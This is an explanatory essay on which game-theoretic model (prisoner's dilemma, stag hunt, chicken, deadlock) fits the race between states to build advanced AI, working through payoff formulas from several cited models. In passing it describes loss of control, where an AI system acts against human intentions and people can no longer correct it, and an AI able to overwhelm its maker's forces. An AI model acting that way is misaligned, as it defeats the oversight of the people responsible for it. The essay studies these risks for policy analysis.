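# Which cooperation game does the governance of advanced AI present?

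## Which games are the candidates, and what does each say about cooperation?

In the governance of advanced AI, governments, companies and international bodies try to limit what developers build and how people use it. The hardest questions concern frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, which need enormous amounts of computing power (compute) to train and run. Some developers aim to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct it.

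A government that takes this fear seriously could hold back its most capable AI, and so could its rival. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several explanations for why they might not, even if both would be safer that way. These explanations involve quite different obstacles.

### Four payoffs

Take two states, usually the United States and China in discussions of AI. Each can restrain, which means holding back the development of the most capable AI, or race, which means pushing ahead as fast as possible. Two choices for each state make four outcomes, and one state's payoffs (numbers for how much it values each outcome) go by four letters:

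| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R | S |
| **State races** | T | P |

T, R, P and S stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. A state gets T if it races while its rival holds back, and S if it holds back while its rival races.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that equilibria are the candidate predictions because if everybody expected some other pair of choices, at least one player would want to depart from it, making the expectation wrong. But a game may have several equilibria, and the definition alone does not determine which one the players reach.

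In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, with A's payoff first. Only the order matters for now.

### Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S

In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both keep silent, both get a light sentence. If one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one. Put restraint for silence and racing for informing:

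| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the dominant strategy because it earns a state 4 instead of 3 against a rival that restrains, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that races. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual racing, although both states prefer mutual restraint. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, call this a "paradox of rationality" and note that conflict scholars quickly recognized it in costly arms races that leave neither side more secure. Trust alone would not produce cooperation, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would give in to the temptation to race.

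That holds for a game played once. If the players expect to meet repeatedly, each has to weigh the gain from defecting now against the cooperation it would lose later, and cooperating can become rational. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds the demanding condition that the payoffs must stay much the same from one round to the next. A surprise attack violates this condition when offence has the advantage, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. An AI race whose winner could shut the loser out for good would violate it too.

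### Stag hunt: R > T and P > S

The stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applies the same order of preferences to armaments. Every state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed among armed rivals. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria and neither side has a dominant strategy, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other side will do.

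The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in why players defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Jervis puts it, a player has offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect, while a stag hunter defects only to protect himself. But a hunter can easily find reasons to doubt the others. Another hunter may misunderstand the situation, fail to control himself when he sees the rabbit, or suspect some third member of the party. Voicing these doubts makes matters worse, because a hunter who hears that others distrust him has more reason to expect them to leave. Governments have a further difficulty, because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

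### Chicken: T > R > S > P

Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both states, so a state that is sure its rival will race does best to hold back. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one state races and the other holds back. In the third, each state chooses at random with particular odds, so sometimes both race. Cooperation fails because each state holds out for the other to give way.

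Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of chicken, so Zagare and Slantchev ask why the Cold War compromise between the superpowers lasted if they were playing this game. Repeating the game does not reliably solve the problem, and Oye argues that it can make cooperation harder, since a driver may refuse to swerve to earn a reputation that will make others swerve later.

### Deadlock and harmony

Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S.

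| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In Deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each state's dominant strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. But in Deadlock both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither wants a bargain to stop. Even if only one state has this preference, moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint can't benefit both, however willing the other is to cooperate.

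Harmony is the opposite case, in which restraint is dominant (R > T and S > P).

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, so governments need no treaty to reach it. A government would prefer restraint regardless of what others did if it believed that its own frontier systems would escape its control before giving it any advantage. Oye's example is the pure free-trader, who thinks open markets are best for his country whatever other countries do.

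These two games get less attention than the others because they leave little to explain, but neglecting them can mislead analysts. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an analyst who observes conflict should suspect deadlock, the more common explanation, before asking why the parties missed a common interest. The warning applies to AI because two states that race could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and their conduct would look the same in all three.

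### Coordination with distributional conflict

Sometimes both sides want a common rule and disagree about which. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, has a version with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains. Both win something if they get off at the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Other writers call this the battle of the sexes. Since the choice is no longer between restraint and racing, the letters T, R, P and S do not apply. Suppose that state A wants a cap on training compute, B wants a licence for each new model, and either rule works only if both adopt it:

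| | B adopts the cap | B adopts the licence |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the cap** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts the licence** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both common rules are equilibria, so once the states have settled on one, neither gains by leaving it. The obstacle is the dispute over whose rule to adopt, which can leave both worse off. If we treat these payoffs as measured amounts, there is also an equilibrium in which each state plays its favourite with probability 3/5. They then choose different rules 52% of the time and each average a payoff of 1.2, less than either would get by accepting the other's rule.

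### How much trust a stag hunt requires

The stag hunt is the game in which beliefs about the rival do the most work, and it is possible to say how much trust is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. A state that restrains earns *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and a state that races earns *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. The two are equal when

*p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

This value is the assurance threshold. A state does better to restrain if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above this threshold. P − S is what a state loses by restraining when its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by restraining when its rival also restrains. The threshold therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

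In an example from Myerson, two people can each treat the other as a friend or aggressively. In the notation used here, R = 50, T = 40, P = 20 and S = 0, so the threshold is 20 / (20 + 10), or two-thirds. A player who thinks the other is 60% likely to cooperate expects 30 from cooperating and 32 from not cooperating, and so doesn't cooperate. Yet mutual cooperation would give each player 50, while each gets only 20 if neither cooperates.

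John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the safer equilibrium of such a game risk-dominant. Where both players have the same payoffs, it is the equilibrium whose action has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who decides by tossing a coin. In Myerson's example, cooperation then has an expected payoff of 25 and aggression 30, so mutual aggression is risk-dominant, as it is whenever the threshold is above one-half. Harsanyi changed his mind about whether rational players should follow safety or the higher payoff. He and Selten first favoured the equilibrium with the higher payoff in the stag hunt, but he later favoured the risk-dominant one.

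The bad equilibrium also persists once people are in it. Myerson imagines an island where everybody expects aggression. An islander who starts acting as a friend cuts his own payoff from 20 to 0 and changes nothing else. Only a leader whom all the islanders accept can shift their expectations together, and states have no such leader above them.

### The security dilemma

Two states that both want mutual restraint may still put *p* too low. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which, as Jervis defines it, many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy that size threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. An AI system that a state trains to find weaknesses in its own computer networks would raise the same problem, because it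 could also find them in a rival's.

Jervis sees fear of being exploited, meaning a very low S, as the strongest force behind the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. The formula supports this. If S rises from 0 to 15 in Myerson's example, the threshold drops from two-thirds to one-third, and mutual restraint becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium, even though neither side has become more trustworthy.

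### How one game becomes another

The prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S. Swapping T and R turns it into a stag hunt, swapping P and S turns it into chicken, and swapping R and P turns it into deadlock. Swapping both T with R and P with S produces harmony. Which game AI presents therefore depends on whether a lead over the rival is worth more than shared safety (T against R), whether falling behind is worse than a race that both sides run (S against P), and whether that race is worse than joint restraint (P against R). In Myerson's example, raising T from 40 to 55 is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The formula then gives a threshold of 4/3, which no probability can reach.

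Beliefs can have the same effect as tastes. Schelling worked this out for surprise attack. In his example peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim −0.5. That is a stag hunt. He then supposed that each side has some known probability of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or an accident, and recalculated the payoffs:

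| Chance that each side attacks when it should not | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With these numbers the game changes at a probability of 0.5. Below that, fear does not affect what the players choose, and above it both attack. Schelling had set out to test the intuition that mutual fear gradually feeds on itself, but his model did not support it.

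The example also shows how two analysts could agree on every fact and still name the game differently. One keeps the original payoffs and calls it a stag hunt with too little trust, while the other includes the risk of attack in the payoffs and calls it a prisoner's dilemma. Most disputes are more substantial than that. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about S. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Soviets built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

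Analysts can also leave an outcome out of the payoff table. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building after considering what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Formal models of the AI race help prevent some of these errors by deriving the payoffs from stated assumptions about the prize and the danger.

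### Where the games came from

Schelling's book did most to bring this way of thinking into the study of world politics. Early game theory dealt mainly with pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Schelling argued that most international conflicts are "mixed-motive" games, in which the sides are rivals but also share interests. The point was less obvious in 1960 than it sounds. Schelling later recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had known that enemies could share interests but, until he read the book, had thought those interests could be separated from the enmity.

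*A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) rejects as a myth the common belief that such games shaped American nuclear strategy from the start. Real game models of strategy were very rare before the later 1960s, and by then the main doctrines were already in place. The peace activist Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the drivers' dare in 1957, but the familiar table for chicken dates only from 1965, when another peace activist, Anatol Rapoport, wrote it down.

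Kenneth Waltz used Rousseau's stag hunt in 1959 to show how the absence of any authority above states defeats their common interests, though Oye points out that Rousseau had used it to show that cooperation was possible. In a 1971 article, Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. Jervis connected the stag hunt to the security dilemma in 1978, and so explained how states that want the same thing can fail to get it.

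## When does the prize for winning make the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is dominant, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that it plausibly is, for two reasons. If competitors accelerate, a state has to accelerate too or become strategically vulnerable. If they hold back, accelerating wins it a decisive first-mover advantage. Most people who fear falling behind would accept the first claim (P > S). The second (T > R) needs more support, because a state that races while its rival holds back gives up the safety of joint restraint, and the prize for winning has to be large enough to outweigh that loss.

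### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest prize anyone has proposed is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination".

According to Bostrom, a project gains such an advantage if its AI is far enough ahead of everyone else's. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to that part of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) notes that the leading project in some historical examples was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that length matters little if AI improves slowly. But if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind could have a far less capable AI when the leader reaches superintelligence.

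Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI have reportedly influenced US policy circles, applied the idea to the rivalry with China. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, opens with the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. For him, part of the prize is avoiding what the winner might do to the loser, so a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone could want to win as much as one that does.

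### How competition drives safety down

Bostrom's book also describes a "race dynamic". *Superintelligence 28*, the guide to a later chapter, summarizes his claim that if the first project to build AI will gain a great deal, projects that are close to building it may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom had already helped build a model of this, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits as the first to formalize the race to the bottom.

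*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

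A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e* multiplied by the safety level, since either team's AI might fail. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

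safety = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with μ = 1 both took full precautions, each would expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team facing a fully careful rival does best by cutting its own safety from 1 to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival's best response is then about 0.70, the best response to that is about 0.62, and so on down to 0.5, where neither gains by cutting further. At that point each team expects only 0.25, and the probability of disaster is one-half. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both would be better off with full precautions, yet neither will keep them while the other does. Safety falls to 0.2 with five teams, but stays at 1 with two teams that mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5).

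In these examples, the winner has to live with the AI it builds, so safety doesn't fall to zero. *Superintelligence 28* also includes an objection from Miles Brundage, who doubts that safety always reduces performance. Customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. To the extent that he is right, a team can't get ahead by neglecting safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a game where unsafe development did bring more speed and a higher payoff. Participants often chose it in every version, even when the maximum private risk was 0.9, though they had far less to lose than a government would.

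In Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With μ = 2 and two bitter rivals, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a follower close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, openness does more good than harm, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

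### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace (restrain) and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk (race).

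Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets A, and the other, which can still adopt the technology later, gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the country that restrains wins with probability *x*, which is below one-half. And if anyone races, both pay *c*, the cost of the added danger from loss of control, misuse or war. The payoffs are therefore:

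| | Formula | If A = 10, B = 2, *x* = 0.3, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 6.6 |
| **R** | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 |
| **P** | 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* | 5 |
| **S** | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* | 3.4 |

Subtracting one row from another shows what each ranking depends on:

- P − S = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B)
- R − P = *c*
- T − R = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*

P is above S whenever winning beats losing, however large the danger, because a rival that races has already imposed *c* on both countries. R is above P whenever there is any danger at all. That leaves T against R, and T is higher if

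(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. If (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) exceeds *c*, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. This condition fits the earlier model well, since enmity in that model corresponds to A − B, and a high μ, like an *x* close to one-half, means that taking risks does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

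In the example the product is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so any *c* between 0 and 1.6 gives a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 1, a country gains 0.6 by racing if its rival restrains and 1.6 if its rival races. Both therefore race, and each ends with 5 instead of the 6 it would have had if both had restrained. If *c* is above 1.6, the game becomes a stag hunt.

If each country would lose 10 in a catastrophe, as much as the winner's whole prize, a threshold of 1.6 means that racing stays dominant until it adds 16 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. With these payoffs, they would be following their incentives. But this limit depends heavily on how bad they consider a catastrophe to be. If they put the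 loss at 100, the limit is only 1.6 percentage points.

### When the prize is too small

The prize shrinks if winning brings less or if losing costs less. Racing also loses its appeal if it barely improves a country's odds. Each row after the first changes one number from the example and keeps *c* at 1:

| | Threshold for *c* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
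| Winner gets less (A = 6) | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 | Stag hunt |
| Loser gets more (B = 6) | 0.8 | 7.8 | 8 | 7 | 6.2 | Stag hunt |
| Racing helps less (*x* = 0.4) | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | Stag hunt |

The game becomes a stag hunt once A falls below 7, B rises above 5 or *x* rises above 0.375. Governments could agree to raise B if each could credibly promise to share the benefits of AGI with the loser. A smaller prize makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In all three stag hunts the assurance threshold is 0.8, so a country that thinks its rival is 70% likely to show restraint still does better to race.

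In this model, restraint means only keeping to the baseline pace. AGI still arrives, and each country has an even chance of losing if both show restraint. Racing against a restrained rival cuts that chance from 50% to 30% in the example, so fear of losing can be enough to make T exceed R. A pause that kept AGI out of both countries' hands would remove this fear, but the model doesn't include that outcome.

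Abraham and colleagues also subtract the whole of *c* from both countries' payoffs whenever either one races, even if the careful country wins. Suppose instead that the danger arises only if a racer wins. A lone racer wins 70% of the time in the example, so the value of *c* at which the prisoner's dilemma ends would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3. Racing would still be dominant at *c* = 1.

### Would winning be decisive?

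A and B are expected values, so a government needn't be certain that victory would be decisive for racing to be dominant. Suppose that a decisive victory means A = 10 and B = 2, while an ordinary one means A = 7 and B = 5. With *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, racing is dominant if the government thinks a decisive victory is more likely than not. If *c* is only 0.3, racing is dominant even if the government is sure that no lead will ever be decisive. In that case, an ordinary commercial and military advantage is enough to produce a prisoner's dilemma, so the argument about world domination matters most to governments that already take the danger seriously.

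People who expect a decisive victory usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces even better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could then be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. It also describes the belief that, past some point, the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

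The winner would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks its advantage would be decisive even against them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions cyberattacks that might leave a rival completely unable to retaliate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without provoking devastating retaliation, which no power has been able to do for decades. Dominance might also come without force. ThinkTankWeekly's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) summarizes a RAND model in which an early lead in AGI becomes permanent because the leader earns more from its better technology and reinvests the money.

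Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might defeat a rival that had only today's systems, but they doubt that it would defeat a rival slightly behind. If AI develops through many small steps, no single step need be decisive, and to prevail a state might have to reach level 30 while its competitor was still at level 15. We therefore can't judge how decisive a lead of a given number of months would be without knowing how fast AI is progressing. Diminishing returns to computing power and data would keep the gap small, while AI that kept finding more efficient ways to train its successors could widen it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a key uncertainty, and it is probably the main point on which the two sides differ.

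Turning a lead in software into military strength could also take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. In 2025 they expected slow progress in robotics to delay that manufacturing, but this reason weakens as robots improve. Organizations can also be slow to adopt AI. According to *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, a press summary of a January 2026 RAND report, the military advantage might go to whichever side best manages the transition to AI, even if the other side has the better algorithm.

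Meanwhile, the technology may spread. In a contribution to Grace's guide, Paul Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong reason to doubt that a small company could take over the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the United States or China could, because they start with a large share of the world's economy and armed forces and would need a far smaller jump.

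States have quicker ways to catch up than waiting for diffusion. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, or steal the leader's model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. To benefit from a stolen model, however, the thief must be able to run and improve it, and the model would soon be out of date if AI were advancing very fast. AI might also help companies fix their security, although it could help attackers too.

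A rival that expected to lose everything might sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles before the leader could finish. This makes a decisive victory less likely but the race more dangerous. AI that could find hidden submarines and warheads might help a winner to dominate, but it also adds danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that even the impression that one side had it could destabilize nuclear deterrence. Anything that lets AI overcome a nuclear rival raises both A and *c*, so it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for racing.

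Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last doubt is whether the winning government would hold the advantage. A decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the AI, and the fast intelligence explosion that is supposed to deliver the advantage makes loss of control more likely. They regard none of these points as conclusive and lower the value of winning only modestly, but in their payoffs that is enough to stop racing from being the dominant strategy.

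### When a government sees little risk

If *c* is small but positive, the RAND model is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the countries gain little by solving it. At *c* = 0.1, each country in the running example would be only 0.1 better off under mutual restraint. If negotiating and monitoring a treaty reduced each country's payoff by more than that, both would be worse off than without the treaty.

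When *c* is negative, P is greater than R, and the countries may be in deadlock. With *c* = −1 in the example, T is 8.6, P is 7, R is 6 and S is 5.4. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c* implausible because they take it to mean that uncontrolled AGI would benefit both countries. But a government deciding how fast to go would also count the gains from getting AGI sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing expect faster growth and cures for diseases to arrive earlier, and expect safety researchers to have more capable systems to study and to help with their work. If *c* means the danger minus these gains, a government that sees a modest danger and large gains is in deadlock.

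Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result without a winner-takes-all prize. They model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by less, with its rival's, so equal progress makes both richer. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means slowing down to match safety research. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria.

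At the lowest risks these firms are in a deadlock, because they prefer racing together to pacing together. This holds when the annual risk of disaster is below the profit growth they would give up by pacing. If racing together raised profits by 10% a year and pacing raised them by 5%, both firms would prefer to race at any constant risk below 5% a year. They would accept risks that high because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the players considered wider social losses, as one would expect a government to do.

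The two governments may also disagree about the danger, although the RAND model assumes they agree. Suppose one thinks *c* is 1 and the other thinks it is −1, with the other numbers as before. The worried government prefers mutual restraint (6) to mutual racing (5), while its rival prefers mutual racing (7) to mutual restraint (6). Even perfect verification would not make mutual restraint attractive to both.

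## When does fear of catastrophe make it a stag hunt?

In the RAND example, racing is dominant as long as the loss from the added danger, *c*, stays below 1.6. Several writers think the real loss is far above any such limit, because a disaster caused by the race would harm the winner as well as the loser. If they are right, a state that races against a restrained rival exposes itself to a danger it could have avoided by holding back too. R is then greater than T, and the race is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma.

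### How the threshold falls as fear grows

Keep the example's other numbers (A = 10, B = 2, *x* = 0.3) and raise *c* from 1 to 3:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| **R** | 6 | 6 |
| **P** | 5 | 3 |
| **S** | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Mutual restraint is now each state's best outcome, though restraining alone is still its worst. To find the assurance threshold, divide P − S, which is 1.6, by the sum of P − S and R − T. Since R − T is *c* − 1.6, that sum is *c*, and the threshold is

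1.6 / *c*.

At *c* = 2, restraint is worthwhile for a state only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to show restraint too. That threshold falls to 53% at *c* = 3 and 10% at *c* = 16. Mutual restraint becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium once *c* passes 3.2.

Fear of catastrophe changes only R − T. The other difference, P − S, stays at 1.6 however large *c* becomes, so the threshold never reaches zero. Abraham and colleagues note that a country in any version of their game will want to accelerate if it believes that its rival will, so even two terrified governments will race if each is sure that the other will.

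That conclusion assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If the danger instead arises only when a racer wins, as in the variant considered earlier, a state that holds back against a racing rival still wins 30% of the time, and so removes 30% of the danger. At *c* = 3 this makes little difference (the threshold is 58%). But once *c* passes about 5.3, S exceeds P, restraint is dominant, and the game is harmony. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where high risk rules out the racing equilibrium, one side's restraint also reduces the danger, because a leader that pauses gives safety research time to catch up, at least until the follower draws level. Whether fear can secure restraint without trust therefore depends on whether one state's restraint reduces the danger while the other races.

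### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the trust dilemma from their opponents' premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises must also accept that a race would be extremely dangerous. They don't argue that superintelligence is near or that it would be hard to control.

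One danger is war between great powers. A nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories first, hoping to keep the war limited. The leading state could avoid this if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could also try to hide its project, but the project's size would make that difficult. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win the race, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

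Katzke and Futerman also expect the race to make loss of control worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its maker's. It would be more likely because a decisive lead requires very fast progress, which leaves developers little time to find methods of control that still work.

The remaining danger they describe is to liberal democracy, which many advocates of racing want to protect. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a coup would be far easier. A secret, hurried project would also give the public no say in how to prevent one.

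Katzke and Futerman's payoff table has R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives an assurance threshold of one-ninth, or 11%. (This takes the second number in each cell as the row player's payoff. In the usual order, the table would show a harmony game, which is not what they describe.) They add that a mild preference for mutual restraint would do as well as an extreme one. The game would still be a stag hunt, but cooperation would require more trust. With R = 3 instead of 10, the threshold is 50%.

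The argument depends on the danger growing with the prize, so it is a good reply to anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects a decisive victory. It is much weaker against a government that wants only an ordinary commercial and military lead, because a rival would be unlikely to start a war over that.

The damage to democracy also differs from the other dangers because it falls only on the winner's own citizens, so in the RAND model it belongs in A. If it cut A from 10 to 6, the threshold at *c* = 3 would drop from 53% to 27%. But leaders who expected to be among the few in charge might not count it as a loss.

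### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in four tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, and revise it as their argument proceeds. They ask readers to attend only to the order of the payoffs, but the thresholds show how much each revision achieves:

| Reason for the revision | T | R | P | S | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
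| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | None: racing is dominant |
| A race brings severe risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None: racing is dominant |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Besides AI that escapes control, their case for lowering P covers misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a build-up of smaller shocks until society breaks down, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend would not remove these other dangers. A race would also weaken safety research. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from the systems at each level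 of capability.

Yet in these tables the danger never turns the game into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract it only from the outcome in which both states race, and leave T at 4. Their doubts about a decisive victory then lower T only to the level of R. Racing is still no worse against a restrained rival and better against one that races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival's restraint would still race. Only the last revision makes R greater than T, and it assumes that governments can make mutual restraint safer and more rewarding than simply not racing. A reader who doubts that such cooperation is possible has reason to reject this revision and keep the third table. Subtracting the danger from T as well, as the RAND model does, would make the argument depend much less on this premise.

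Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. The formula treats the probability of the rival's restraint as given, but a government partly determines it by its own conduct. A government that races gives its rival a reason to race too and may convince it that restraint was never possible, so racing in the belief that a race is inevitable may make one inevitable.

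### How bad is disaster compared with victory?

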